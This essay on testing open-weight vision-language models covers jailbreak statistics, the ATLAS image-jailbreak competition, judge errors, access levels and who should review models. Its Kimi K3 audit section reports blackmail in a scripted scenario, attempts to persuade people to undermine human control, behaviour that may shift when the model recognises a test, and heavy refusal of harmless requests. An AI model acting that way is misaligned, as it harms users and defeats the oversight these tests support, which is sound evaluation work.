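If about 300 independent attempts all fail, testers can say with 95 per cent confidence that the success rate is no higher than 1 per cent. At a 1 per cent success rate, an attacker who makes 100 independent attempts has a 63 per cent chance of succeeding at least once (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰). Lowering the limit to 0.1 per cent takes about 3,000 failures in a row, and 0.01 per cent takes about 30,000. Even if Kimi K3 had failed all ten of its attempts at the British and American institutes' simulated network, the institutes could have ruled out only success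 rates above 26 per cent.

Three hundred trials can also provide less evidence than the number suggests. If the testers tried 30 harmful requests ten times each, and the model treats a given request the same way every time, they have only 30 independent observations, and the limit rises to 9.5 per cent. An average success rate of 1 per cent could mean that every request works once in 100 tries, so a patient attacker can get anything, or that one request in 100 always works and the others never do. A useful report gives the number of requests, the number of tries at each and the upper limit.

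The limit only covers attacks like the ones in the test. Three thousand failed attacks using invisible pixel changes don't show whether a picture of readable text would succeed. Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026) reviewed 210 safety benchmarks in *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* and found that 94 per cent acknowledged uncertainty, typically in a disclaimer. They suggest treating a measured failure rate as a lower bound on the risk in use and adding a safety margin, as engineers do when they build a bridge to carry more than its expected load. Nobody yet knows how large the margin should be for an AI model, so for now reviewers would have to use their judgement.

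### Why testers who adapt find more

Most benchmarks are fixed lists. Of the 210 that Yu and colleagues examined, 89 per cent used data fixed in advance, and 81 per cent tested only for risks their makers already knew about. Fixed lists are good for comparing two versions of a model, but developers can train against them, and they test each defence against only one kind of problem.

Suppose a model is vulnerable to 1 per cent of the possible ways of presenting each harmful request. A fixed test that presents each request once will find the weakness in about one request in 100. A tester who tries 100 presentations of each request will find it in about 63 in 100. A tester who learns from each refusal which presentations to abandon should need fewer tries.

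ATLAS 2025, a competition to jailbreak vision-language models, shows how much the result of a test depends on the tester. Ying, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Pushing the Limits of Safety*, report that 86 teams registered. In the first phase, teams had three weeks to prepare a picture and a short text for each of 180 harmful requests. They had the weights of both target models, Qwen2-VL-7B and InternVL2-8B, which are open. The best 20 teams went on to a second phase, with 150 new requests in harder categories and a third model that they could not inspect. The score was the average success rate across the models, as judged by a language model. The table shows every team that came in the top three in either phase.

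| Team | First phase | Second phase |
|---|---|---|
| team_palm17 | 96.95 (1st) | 66.22 (9th) |
| team_smarttack | 95.56 (2nd) | 80.89 (6th) |
| Renaissance | 94.17 (3rd) | 66.67 (8th) |
| SuperIdol'smile | 85.28 (6th) | 89.33 (2nd) |
| MR-CAS | 81.11 (9th) | 89.11 (3rd) |
| You are the challenger | 66.67 (15th) | 93.56 (1st) |

No entrant finished in the top three in both phases. The requests, the models and the access all changed between phases, so it is impossible to say which change hurt the early leaders. The eventual winner had studied its weak result and changed how it divided its material between the picture and the typed text.

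The 19 valid scores in the second phase ranged from 17.11 to 93.56, although all the teams worked with the same models and the same requests. A developer who had hired the last-placed team would have thought the models fairly safe. Six of the 19 teams scored above 80, so a developer who picked one team at random would have had a 32 per cent chance of getting one that good. Picking three would have raised the chance of getting at least one to 70 per cent. These teams were also those that remained from a larger field, and an ordinary tester would probably do worse.

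One team's program adjusted each new attempt according to the model's last answer. Switching the adjustment off lowered the success rate by four to five percentage points on each of four models, so adapting added little to an attack that already worked more than 80 per cent of the time. Adapting matters far more when the standard attack fails, as it did with the fully retrained Qwen2-VL model, which resisted the ordinary image attack but not the one designed to survive retraining.

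The best remedy is to invite several independent teams and let them adapt to what they find. This need not cost much. The ATLAS prizes totalled $2,500, although the entrants also gained publicity and supplied their own labour. A developer could run a fixed test on every version of a model and save the open-ended attacks for the version it intends to release.

### What counts as a success

Many studies count every answer that isn't a refusal as a successful attack. Ren, Dras and Naseem (2025) show in *Seeing the Threat* how misleading this can be. They used a judge model, GPT-4o-mini, to sort answers into refusals, answers that missed the request, and real successes. The judge then rated how specific and useful the harmful answers were on a five-point scale. It rated each answer three times and the majority decided, with people checking the borderline cases.

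They tried the scheme on four open models and four sets of attacks. The last column of the table below shows the success rate that the cruder method would have given.

| Model | Refused | Missed the request | Real success | "Success" if every non-refusal counts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 Vision | 20% | 76% | 4% | 80% |
| LLaVA-1.5 | 36% | 15% | 48% | 64% |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 39% | 1% | 59% | 61% |
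| InternVL2.5 | 42% | 1% | 57% | 58% |

Of the four models, Llama is the most vulnerable on the crude measure but by far the least vulnerable on the better one. In many of its stray answers, it refused a request nobody had made, saying it could not identify people even when the picture contained only text. Those answers are harmless for a company worried about helping criminals. But the protection comes from the model's confusion, so someone who improved its reading might remove that protection without changing its refusal training.

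The division into three groups is still debatable. The refusals in the table include partial ones, in which the model gives only some of the help. If those counted as successes, LLaVA's rate would rise from 48 to 67 per cent and InternVL's from 57 to 65, which would reverse their order. The severity ratings also need care, because InternVL's published overall score is 1.43 on a scale with a maximum of 1.

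Some test requests should not be in the test. Ren and colleagues found that one widely used set includes a question about remedies for high blood pressure among the requests a model must refuse. Commercial developers generally want their models to answer such questions, with a warning. Removing the requests for professional advice lowered the measured attack success rates, so part of the measured vulnerability came from a disagreement about what models should refuse.

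Judges make mistakes even when the definition is clear. If p is the true success rate, s the share of real successes that the judge recognises and f the share of failures that it wrongly counts as successes, then

measured rate = s × p + f × (1 − p)

Suppose 1 per cent of attempts truly succeed, and the judge detects 90 per cent of the successes but records 5 per cent of the failures as successes. The measured success rate is then 5.85 per cent, and about 85 per cent of the recorded successes are errors. When successes are rare, people should therefore check every recorded success by hand, along with a sample of the recorded failures to estimate how many successes the judge missed. The ATLAS organisers used a single judge model, found it unreliable on borderline answers, and recommend using several judge models or a mixture of judge models and people. Yu and colleagues, who criticise benchmarks,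 had a similar problem with their own benchmark of mental-health conversations with teenagers. Their judge model agreed with an expert on 77 per cent of 30 sampled answers.

A pass or fail result also doesn't show how bad a failure is. In the review, 79 per cent of benchmarks relied mainly or entirely on pass rates. Only 36 of the 210 distinguished between levels of harm, and only 14 of those gave a principled reason for their levels. *VSF-Med* (Sadanandan and Behzadan, 2025) offers a finer scale for models that read medical images. Two judge models score each answer from 0 to 4 on eight dimensions, such as leaking confidential data or affecting a clinical decision, and the total determines the level of risk. Using a second judge is sensible, though two language models may miss the same problems. Adding up the scores is harder to defend, because an answer with the worst possible score for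 its effect on clinical decisions and zero for everything else totals 4 and counts as low risk.

Yu and colleagues would also weight each failure rate by how often people make that kind of request:

calibrated frequency = (1 − refusal rate) × how common the request is

Claude 3 Haiku refused 97.8 per cent of self-harm requests and 95.1 per cent of hateful ones, which look like similar results. But hateful requests were nearly three times as common in a large collection of real conversations, so by this formula the model would comply with a hateful request about six times as often. (In the same published table, the results for violent and sexual content don't follow from the formula. The figures for how common they are seem to have changed places.)

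This weighting helps estimate everyday misuse, but it can mislead in a security review. Attackers don't choose requests in proportion to their popularity, and past conversations can't show how common hostile images will be once agents start paying bills. In those cases, it is better to assume that someone will try the attack and to estimate the resources it would require.

### The hardware needed to hold a large model

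Someone who wants to test Kimi K3 in private has to load it first. It has 2.8 trillion parameters, and Moonshot published it in a format called MXFP4, which stores each parameter in 4 bits and adds an 8-bit scaling number for every block of 32. That comes to 4.25 bits per parameter:

2.8 × 10¹² × 4.25 ÷ 8 ≈ 1.5 × 10¹² bytes

The model's estimated size is about 1.5 terabytes, close to the published figure of about 1.4 terabytes for the compressed form of K3.1 Pro, which has the same number of parameters. Just to hold the model, a tester needs at least 19 graphics cards with 80 gigabytes of memory each. Such cards usually come in servers of eight, so the tester needs three servers, or two if the cards have 141 gigabytes each. At an assumed rent of $2.50 per card per hour, three servers cost about $10,000 a week.

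White-box attacks need more memory, because calculating how each pixel affects the answer requires storing intermediate results from the whole model. Retraining needs far more. A common method keeps about 16 bytes for every parameter, or 45 terabytes for K3, which would fill 560 of the smaller cards. Some methods need less memory because they train only a small add-on, and most reviewers would have to use one of these to test how easily a criminal could remove the model's refusals.

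A tester can avoid most of this expense. The image encoder alone fits on a laptop and is enough to start looking for misreadings. To test for jailbreaks, the tester can pay a hosting company for each request. One researcher audited K3 this way within two weeks of its release. In *Kimi K3 Safety Audit*, Agarwal (2026) put several thousand questions to the model, covering honesty, persuasion, refusals and dangerous knowledge. All the tests used text, so the audit did not show how K3 handles hostile images.

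### What testers miss without the weights

A tester who pays by the request sees only the model's answers. Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024) argue in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* that this is not enough for a rigorous audit. With white-box access, auditors can build stronger attacks, examine the model's internal workings and retrain it. Casper and colleagues also want auditors to have "outside-the-box" access to the developer's documentation, training data, code and internal test results, which would help auditors decide where to look.

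A team in the ATLAS competition measured the first of these advantages on a Qwen model, and Ying and colleagues report the results. Disguised requests succeeded 64.6 per cent of the time without the weights and 91.6 per cent when the team also used the weights to adjust the pixels. A black-box tester using the same disguises would therefore have missed more than a quarter of the possible successes. However, the team was testing its own method, and other attacks in the competition achieved very high rates with readable pictures alone, so white-box access matters most when the easy attacks have stopped working.

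Ren and colleagues found that LLaVA can pick up the gist of a harmful request typed in a picture even when it can't read the text accurately. A black-box tester would probably have concluded that such pictures can't carry a harmful request to the model, because it couldn't read them accurately when asked. The researchers took the vectors that the connector passes to the language model, arranged in a 24 by 24 grid, and looked up the word in the model's vocabulary whose vector was closest to each. The results included "illegal", "method" and "organ", which reflected the request, and pictures of this kind did get harmful answers from LLaVA. The matching is loose, and some related words could turn up by chance among 576 positions, so this method is better for explaining a known failure than for finding new ones.

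Outsiders have the least access to an open-weight model before release, when a review is most useful, because they can usually use only the hosted service. The developer could let evaluators run their own code on its machines, or invite them to work on its premises, without giving them a copy of the weights. These precautions are essential for companies that keep their models closed and worry about theft. A developer that is about to publish its weights has much less to lose from a leak, unless the review persuades it not to publish.

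### Same weights, different behaviour

Agarwal tested K3 on Moonshot's own service, which filtered requests and let the model reason before it answered. Agarwal also tested it on an outside host that ran the official weights with no filter and with reasoning switched off.

| Measure | Moonshot's service | Official weights on an outside host |
|---|---|---|
| Blackmail in a scripted scenario | 4% | 22–26% |
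| Honesty score (out of 1) | 0.94 | 0.51 |
| Attempts to persuade people to undermine human control | 7% | 95% |
| Refusals of harmless requests | 70% | 4% |
| Refusals of harmful requests | 98% | 86.5% |

The range for blackmail comes from two ways of judging the same 100 runs. A reviewer who used only Moonshot's service would have described the model as honest, cautious and rather annoying, but on the other host it was helpful and much less trustworthy. Many of the refusals on Moonshot's service were empty replies, which Agarwal attributes to the filter in front of the model.

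The comparison can't show how much of the difference the filter caused, because the reasoning setting changed too. Separating their effects would require testing all four combinations of filter and reasoning. One person did the audit, and its list of runs describes the blackmail figures differently from its main text. The exact numbers may therefore need correcting, but the gaps are too large for that to matter much.

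Hosts can also differ in how they handle images. If the developer's service compresses uploads and a customer's host doesn't, an attack that relies on invisible changes to an image may work only on the customer's host.

Before release, the most important tests are on the bare weights in the least favourable settings, since a criminal with a copy can choose the settings. A deployer needs to test the service it will use. Other people should be able to repeat either test, and a model name such as "Kimi K3" is not enough information for that. Yu and colleagues recommend recording the service's address and the date, a checksum (a short code that identifies the exact files), the numerical precision, the standing instructions and the version of the judge.

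### Models that recognise a test

A driver who spots the examiner's car may slow down. Something similar can happen when a language model notices that a scenario is artificial, and K3 noticed very often. Agarwal read 100 of its reasoning records and found an explicit statement in every one that the situation was a test. In 53 of them K3 named Anthropic, and in 42 it quoted the name of the test, "agentic misalignment". The scenarios come from a published study, so the likely explanation is that K3 had read about them during training. (Two judge models found such statements in only 93 and 73 of the 100 records, partly because they saw shortened versions.)

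If a is the share of runs in which the model recognises the test, r₁ its rate of bad behaviour in those runs and r₂ its rate in the others, then

measured rate = a × r₁ + (1 − a) × r₂

If a = 90 per cent, r₁ = 2 per cent and r₂ = 20 per cent, the measured rate in the test is 3.8 per cent. In real use, where the model has nothing to recognise, the rate would be 20 per cent.

It is unclear whether K3 behaves like this. On the outside host, it identified the blackmail scenario as a test in 91 per cent of runs but still resorted to blackmail in about a quarter. It never misbehaved in a scenario where it could let someone die, which it recognised as a test in 98 per cent of runs. It never misbehaved in a scenario about leaking information either, though it recognised that test in only 36 per cent of runs. The blackmail runs can't settle the question because K3 made no mention of a test in only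 about nine of the 100.

For image attacks, the effect of a model recognising a test should depend on the attacker's goal. An invisible pattern that makes the encoder mistake a car for a boat works before the language model can detect anything suspicious. A jailbreak or an injected instruction works only if the language model follows it, and a famous test image could prompt the model to refuse. Testers can reduce this risk by writing new scenarios that resemble real invoices and web pages, keeping them private, and reporting results separately for runs in which the model mentions a test. These measures won't catch every case, because a model may recognise a test without mentioning it.

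### Terms of use and criminal law

Companies that sell access to models often forbid the kinds of requests that security testers have to make. During the K3 audit, OpenAI revoked Agarwal's access key for "prohibitive biological use". Agarwal had been using OpenAI's models for comparison and as judges on standard questions about dangerous biology. The tests had already run, so the results were not lost, but the revocation shows that a company with no part in making an open model can interrupt an audit of it. To reduce this risk, a tester can ask for permission in advance or use an open-weight judge on private hardware.

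A company cannot authorise anyone to break the criminal law, and bans on child abuse imagery generally apply to anyone who makes or possesses it, whatever the reason. In *Letter from Lord Hanson to Lord Davies detailing government amendments* (2025), Hanson, a Home Office minister, wrote that companies were "legally blocked, or face significant legal risk" if they tested whether an AI system could produce such material. The same was true of extreme pornography and of intimate images made without consent. The Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that works to remove child abuse images from the internet, said in *AI imagery getting more ‘extreme’ as IWF welcomes new rules* (2025) that testers risked committing an offence if they created a criminal image by accident.

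These laws still apply to the models discussed here, which answer in text, because British law also bans possessing written advice on abusing children. A tester who jailbreaks a model on that subject could end up with an illegal document.

Parliament has created a way to protect testers, though it isn't complete. The *Crime and Policing Act 2026* received Royal Assent on 29 April 2026. Section 111 allows ministers to make regulations that give authorised testers a defence to a list of offences, including the one on written advice. Ministers can charge fees and attach conditions, and the regulations can make it a crime to break those conditions. The government's announcement, *New law to tackle AI child abuse images at source*, named AI developers and charities such as the Internet Watch Foundation as possible testers.

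Section 111 of the *Crime and Policing Act* has been in force since 29 June 2026, but it only gives ministers the power to create the defence through regulations. Both Houses of Parliament must approve the regulations, and ministers must then authorise each tester. In August 2026, the text of the Act still contained only that power. Unless ministers have since made the regulations, a tester in December 2026 has no more protection than before.

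In the meantime, a tester could stop the model as soon as it begins to comply and count the attack as a success. This lowers the legal risk but doesn't remove it. It also uses the same crude measure that made Llama look so vulnerable, because nobody finds out whether the rest of the answer would have been harmful.

The wording also leaves a gap for models that take images. It covers tests of whether a system can create prohibited material or help someone create it, but a reviewer may also need to know, for example, whether a model will describe or sort abuse photographs that a user uploads. To test that directly, the reviewer would have to possess the photographs, which the definition probably does not cover. Until ministers clarify the definition, developers would do better to leave that test to organisations that already handle such material lawfully.

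## Who should carry out the review

Ministers who authorise testers under the new British law will have to decide whom to trust, as will anyone who commissions a review of an open vision-language model. The developer knows the model best but has an interest in the launch going ahead. Outsiders have less of a stake in the launch, but they usually have less to work with. Developers, security companies, academics and government institutes have all reviewed AI models in the past few years, so we can judge them partly on their record.

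### Four questions about independence

People often call a tester independent simply because it is a separate organisation from the developer. That means little if the developer still controls the work. Four questions are more informative:

1. Who pays for the review?
2. Who chooses the tests?
3. Who controls publication of the results?
4. Who can delay the release?

Who pays the testers matters because testers want repeat business. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) compares AI companies that hire their own evaluators with the banks that paid credit rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis. A bank that didn't get a top rating from one agency could try another. Suppose a weak model has a 30 per cent chance of passing any one tester's review, and the testers reach their verdicts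 independently. A developer that tries five testers then has an 83 per cent chance (1 − 0.7⁵) of getting at least one pass that it can publish.

A developer that chooses the tests can skew a review without anyone lying. If it orders only text tests, the report can be accurate and still leave buyers uninformed about how the model handles images. A developer that controls publication can also skew the review by releasing only the good results.

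The fourth question is whether the reviewer has the power to delay a release. A professor with a research grant may be independent of the developer on the first three counts and still have no such power.

These are matters of degree, and the source of funding isn't always decisive. One laboratory might take a fixed fee from the developer in advance but choose its own tests and have a contract that lets it publish its findings after 30 days, whatever they are. Another might rely on charitable donations but have promised to publish only what the developer approves. Most buyers should trust the first laboratory more.

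Contracts don't cover everything, either. Kalkar and colleagues point out that today's evaluators often share friends, former employers and opinions with the staff of the companies they examine, so both groups may overlook the same risks. For example, an evaluator who has focused on bioweapons for years may not think to test the model with a garage invoice.

| Candidate | Who pays | Who chooses the tests | Who controls publication | Can it delay the release? |
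|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Developer | Developer | Developer | Yes |
| Company hired by the developer | Developer | Whoever the contract names | Usually the developer | Only if the developer agrees |
| Company acting on its own | Itself, in the hope of customers | Itself | Itself | No |
| Unaffiliated researchers | Universities, grants or their own pockets | Themselves | Themselves | No |
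| Government institute | Taxpayers | The institute | The institute and its political masters | Only with legal powers |
| Model repository | Repository | Repository | Repository | Only on its own site |
| Deployer | Deployer | Deployer | Deployer | Only its own product |

The most independent candidates have the least power over the release. A good reviewer also needs access to the model, the skill to attack it, and enough money and time, which independent reviewers do not always have.

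### What developers have done themselves

OpenAI's *GPT-4V(ision) System Card* (2023) is an early and unusually detailed account of how a developer tested image input, in this case for GPT-4V, the version of GPT-4 that could read images. OpenAI finished training the model in 2022, began giving outsiders access in March 2023 and published the card that September.

The first outside testers came through Be My Eyes, which builds tools for people with impaired vision. Nearly 200 blind and low-vision people tried the model at first, and by September the group had grown to 16,000, requesting about 25,000 descriptions a day. They found that the model made basic mistakes with great confidence, such as describing to one tester a dish that was not on the menu. More than a thousand other early users tried the model over three months, and OpenAI studied samples of their requests to see which risks came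 up in practice.

OpenAI also recruited outside experts to attack the model, and reported on six areas, including medical advice, hateful content and weaknesses specific to images. The experts found, for example, that when they showed the model several state flags and asked where to move, it favoured whichever flag came first. They also got it to praise lesser-known hate groups by showing it the groups' symbols.

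To test for jailbreaks, OpenAI turned a large set of existing text attacks into screenshots. In a second test, it replaced up to two words in each harmful request with pictures, such as a knife for a violent verb. This is a sensible design because the request stays the same while the medium changes, a comparison that OpenRT's figures could not provide.

OpenAI then added training examples that mixed pictures and words, after which the model refused 97.2 per cent of requests for illicit advice. OpenAI also used software to read any text in uploaded images and passed that text to a moderation filter. With both changes, GPT-4V refused every request in the screenshot test.

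OpenAI used picture substitution to make both training data and tests, so the 97.2 per cent figure may overstate how well the model resists other kinds of attack. The perfect score depends partly on filters that run on OpenAI's servers. A developer of an open-weight model could publish similar filters, but could not make anyone use them. The card also describes no tests using invisible changes to pixels or instructions planted by a third party, although altered images misled GPT-4V in another study that year.

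OpenAI controlled the choice of tests, the publication and the release. It thanked 25 outside experts by name but noted that their participation was not an endorsement. The review still had substance. OpenAI published embarrassing failures and declared the model unfit for any medical function. It had also held back image input while it worked on the problems, a step that a fully independent outsider could not have taken.

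Publishers of open models differ widely in the safety information they provide. Thinking Machines described its early tests of Inkling, which included images. Alibaba (2026) launched the open-weight Qwen3.5 with claims about reasoning, coding, work as an agent and low running costs, but those claims don't cover how the model handles a hostile image. Moonshot released Kimi K2.5 without publishing a safety evaluation. For Meta's Llama 4 Maverick, buyers can consult the outside test in OpenRT to see how the model handles a picture of a harmful request.

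Google, which publishes the Gemma models, offers deployers a tool. In Google's *Safer and Multimodal*, the company recommends placing ShieldGemma 2, a filter built from Gemma 3, in front of a vision-language model to screen incoming images. It reports the filter's performance on its own internal benchmark as an F1 score, which combines precision (the share of flagged images that deserve it) with recall (the share of bad images that the filter catches):

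F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

Google reports the filter's "optimal" score, which is its best score when its sensitivity is tuned to the test. The filter may do worse for an insurer whose photos look nothing like those in Google's test. A filter trained to recognise harmful pictures is also unlikely to flag an invoice with an instruction in the corner, because the picture itself is harmless.

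Developers could make these reports far more useful with little extra work by giving the same few facts each time, starting with which image attacks they ran. Buyers could then also see which facts a developer had left out.

### A security company tests Mistral

In May 2025 Enkrypt AI, an American company that sells AI security products, published the results of an attack on two vision-language models from the French company Mistral, Pixtral-Large and Pixtral-12B. Its main finding was that the models were 60 times more likely than OpenAI's GPT-4o and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet to produce text that could assist the sexual exploitation of children. For chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, the figure was 18 to 40 times.

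For its *Multimodal Mistral Red Teaming Report* (2025), Enkrypt AI wrote 500 requests about child exploitation and 200 about weapons, then converted each into a pair of image and text. It tested Pixtral-Large through Amazon's cloud and Pixtral-12B through Mistral's own service. People helped review the answers. On average, 68 per cent of the requests produced harmful content, and for weapons the rate was 90 per cent.

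Those raw rates are alarming enough. The multiples are much shakier, partly because the text of the report does not give the rates for GPT-4o and Claude. We can work out roughly what they must have been:

| Claim | Pixtral's rate | Implied rate for the other models | Harmful answers that implies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weapons, 18 times | 90% | 5% | 10 of 200 |
| Weapons, 40 times | 90% | 2.25% | 4 or 5 of 200 |
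| Child exploitation, 60 times | About 59% | About 1% | About 5 of 500 |

The 59 per cent is an estimate that assumes the overall figure of 68 per cent is an average over all 700 requests. If Enkrypt instead averaged the two tests' rates, Pixtral's rate for child exploitation was 46 per cent and the other models gave about four harmful answers. Either way, the "60 times" depends on very few harmful answers from the competitors. Six harmful answers instead of five would have cut the multiple from about 60 to about 50. The gap between 59 and 1 per cent, which should concern a buyer more, would barely have changed.

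The report also describes its comparisons carelessly. It applies the 60-fold figure to both Pixtral models in one place and only to Pixtral-Large in another. For weapons, the summary gives a figure of 40 times, but a later page gives 18. Enkrypt first says the weapons test covered chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear topics, and later says it covered chemistry, biology and cybersecurity. It does not explain how it accessed GPT-4o and Claude, so some of the difference could come from filters on OpenAI's and Anthropic's services rather than from the models.

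Enkrypt's bar for success was low in places. In the child exploitation test, a model could fail by using suggestive language or by not ending the conversation, as well as by giving real help. And Enkrypt reports no test with the same requests typed out. Its press release, Enkrypt AI (2025), blames "prompt injections buried within image files", but a Pixtral that would have answered the typed version anyway had no safeguard for the image to evade. (These attacks are jailbreaks in any case, not injections.)

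Outsiders can't easily settle these doubts because Enkrypt responsibly withheld nearly all of its material on child exploitation and blacked out parts of the answers it did print. A public body or a specialist charity could have checked the full records privately and confirmed the rates.

Enkrypt does well on the four questions. It picked the tests and published the results, and there is no sign that Mistral paid it. But it has a commercial interest in the findings. It recommends safety training, filters, constant testing and monitoring, and the download page for its *Multimodal Mistral Safety Report* (2025) lists products for "AI Risk Detection", "AI Risk Removal" and "AI Risk Monitoring". Selling remedies gives a tester a reason to find too many problems, just as being hired by the developer gives it a reason to find too few. Kalkar and colleagues would forbid evaluators to sell repairs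 or advice to the companies they evaluate. As worded, that rule would still let a firm like Enkrypt sell filters to those companies' worried customers.

A Mistral spokesperson told Davies, in *Mistral AI models '60 times more prone' to generate child sexual exploitation*, that the company had a zero-tolerance policy on child safety, would examine the results in detail and was "partnering with Thorn" on testing for this weakness. Thorn is a non-profit that builds technology to protect children from sexual abuse. Its spokesperson said Thorn was not currently working with Mistral on any such testing, although the two were in discussions.

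Mistral AI had joined a child-safety initiative with Thorn and other companies the year before and promised to publish progress reports, so the spokesperson may have innocently been referring to that wider partnership. But a customer who read only Mistral's statement would have believed that a respected charity was already attacking the models. When a developer cites an outside tester, the tester should publicly confirm what it examined and when.

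### Researchers with no stake in the model

Academics and other unaffiliated researchers have done most of the published work on image attacks, including the 2023 study that called for testing before deployment. They pick their own questions and publish what they find. They also have a professional reason to improve the tests, which a company with a launch date may not have.

For example, Li and Liu at Shanghai Jiao Tong University tested whether models give safe answers for the right reasons. Suppose someone photographs a bottle of bleach and asks whether a child can drink it. The model should say no, but if it still says no when the label is changed to apple juice, it was probably reacting to the word "child" without reading the label. In *EviSafe*, Li and Liu (2026) built 1,181 scenarios with images and text, and 2,452 altered versions in which something relevant to safety had changed.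 They concluded that the models they tested were not reliably safe for the right reasons. A count of refusals would not have shown this, and a developer satisfied with that count might not have looked further.

Academic comparisons can also correct assumptions about open models. *REVAL*, a set of tests from March 2025, found that most open models resisted jailbreaks less than half the time, but that Microsoft's open Phi-3-Vision was better than GPT-4o at refusing to engage with pornographic, bloody or violent pictures. Both models are now old, so the result is useful mainly as a reminder that openness does not determine how well a developer has trained a model to refuse.

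Outsiders can fill gaps that developers leave, and can do so rigorously on a low budget, but their work usually comes late. Independent researchers published a safety evaluation of Kimi K2.5 in April 2026, more than two months after Moonshot released the weights. Agarwal's audit of Kimi K3 also came after the release, but it tested GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro with the same procedure over the same period, which gave readers the comparison rates that Enkrypt's text lacked.

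Researchers can review a developer without testing its models. The *Mistral Transparency Report*, from the Stanford research centre CRFM, scored what Mistral discloses and gave it zero on one question about how it collects training data from the web. Such scores help other testers, who need to know what a model was trained on before they can guess where it will fail.

Academic reviewers cannot demand unreleased weights, and their work may stop when a doctoral student graduates. They have no duty to test a little-known model that insurers rely on when a famous one would make a better paper. They also face legal risk. Stanford HAI's *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations*, which followed a workshop with colleagues from MIT and Princeton, calls for legal protection for outside evaluators and more standardised methods. Agarwal lost access to OpenAI's models during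 the K3 audit, which shows why legal protection would help.

### Government institutes

Governments can afford the hardware that most academics lack. For CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), for example, American officials downloaded the weights from Hugging Face and ran them on cloud servers they controlled, so Z.ai could not watch the tests or adjust the model during them. They used the compressed version that Z.ai itself seems to serve to customers. They also reproduced two of Z.ai's published scores to confirm that they had set the model up correctly, a check that would improve many academic papers.

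CAISI's hijacking test comes closest to the problem of hostile images. The model worked as an agent in a simulated office, with emails, calendar entries and documents in which CAISI had hidden an attacker's instructions. The test covered four attacker goals and three places to hide the instructions. For each combination of goal and place, CAISI picked whichever of 31 publicly known attacks worked best in a trial run, as a real attacker with time to practise might do, and then measured that attack on fresh cases.

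None of the public attacks succeeded against GLM-5.2. CAISI then used an automated system that kept generating new attacks aimed at the model. GLM-5.2 resisted these for longer than the other open models tested, but not as long as the closed American ones. This test covered only one attack goal and one place to hide the attack, so the ranking is less certain than the first result.

GLM-5.2 refused most of 30 plainly malicious hacking requests, even with the most effective of 30 public jailbreaks. But when CAISI gave it ten tasks that involved building working attacks on software, with no stated bad intent, it refused none.

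Z.ai had published no results of its own on hacking, hijacking or refusals, so CAISI's assessment gave buyers information that was otherwise missing. However, it came out a month after the weights became available for anyone to download. Z.ai released the model on 16 June 2026, and CAISI finished the assessment on 8 July and published it on 17 July (CAISI, 2026). Neither this assessment nor the one that UK AISI / CAISI published before Kimi K3's weights came out describes a test with images.

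CAISI takes no money from the companies it examines and chooses its own tests, but it is not fully neutral. It is part of a government that wants American companies to stay ahead of Chinese ones, and its reports measure how far Chinese models trail. Officials also held back its DeepSeek-R1 results for months. One reason to trust the GLM-5.2 report is that some of its findings, such as the model's resistance to hijacking, don't serve the government's interest.

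A tester from a country with no stake in the outcome would help. The *NAAIMES Best Practice Document* (2026), from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, describes outside evaluators as crucial to trusted adoption of advanced AI. The network's ten members, including Britain, the United States, Japan, Kenya and the European Union, hope to build shared methods of measurement. China, where developers train many of the best open models, is not a member, so no member can easily ask Moonshot or Alibaba for weights before release.

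### Repositories and deployers

Nearly every open model is published through a repository such as Hugging Face, so a check there would cover almost all of them. However, the repository could not attack every upload by hand, and it has a business reason to welcome more uploads. A strict rule would also push some developers to another site. It might work better to ask each uploader of a vision-language model whether anyone has tested it against hostile images, and to show the answer beside the download button. This would cost little to run, and admitting that a model was untested would embarrass a large company more than a student.

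Deployers know their products best, and hosts such as NVIDIA leave product testing to them. An insurer deploying a model, for example, can test its product and hold it back if the results are bad. But it has little reason to publish what it learns, so the next insurer has to repeat the work.

Deployers also depend on suppliers for information about the system. Kalkar and colleagues describe how Michigan's unemployment insurance agency relied on an outside company for data about the algorithm it was using. When the state's auditors asked for that data, the agency could not provide it completely or on time, which hampered the audits. Open weights reduce this problem because a deployer can give the model itself to a tester, but they don't reveal how the developer trained it.

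### Ways to divide the work

No candidate reviewer combines independence, access, money and power over the release, so most proposals split the work. These proposals look different to a small developer. Suppose a university group has retrained an 8-billion-parameter model to read handwritten medical forms and wants to publish the weights, but has no budget for a review.

**Developers test their own models and invite others where useful.** This is roughly the view of the large AI companies. The *FMF Technical Report on Third Party Assessments* (2025), from their industry body, the Frontier Model Forum, describes a process in which internal teams first measure what a model can do and then test whether the safeguards hold. Outside assessors can confirm the results or add expertise "where appropriate". The developer already has the weights, the specialists and the power to fix what it finds,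 and it doesn't have to wait for an outside reviewer. But the first three questions then all have the same answer, and the developer also decides when an outside assessment is appropriate.

The university group would test its own model. It would need only a free toolkit and an afternoon on one graphics card to cover the common image attacks. However, its members are experts in handwriting and may not recognise a weak test, and nobody else would check their work.

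A newer version of this arrangement places outside evaluators within the company. Kalkar and colleagues report that in September 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI promised to embed independent evaluators, give them privileges like those of employees, and let them see models before deployment. Anthropic then formed a partnership with the consulting firm Accenture. This could give outsiders the early access they have lacked. But disputes over what the evaluators may publish began almost at once, and both companies mainly keep their strongest models closed. The idea offers little to the university group, which has no security department for evaluators to join.

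*Public vs Private Bodies* (2024), which draws on nine systems of oversight in high-risk industries, recommends that public bodies take a direct part in safety-critical tests, especially those that need access to a model's internals. Private firms would do other tests and audits under public supervision. The reasons are the scale of the risk, the sensitivity of the information and the high cost of checking companies' claims. A large jurisdiction might need hundreds of public staff.

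The second reason is weaker for open models, because once the weights are public, any competent firm can examine the internals without being given confidential information. Before release, a public institute is still easier to trust with the files than a private firm, so the argument is strongest for that short period and for tests of hacking ability. A university's form-reading model, however, would be near the bottom of any government's list of models to review. Unless the rules exempted the university group, it would have to buy a test it can't afford from a private firm.

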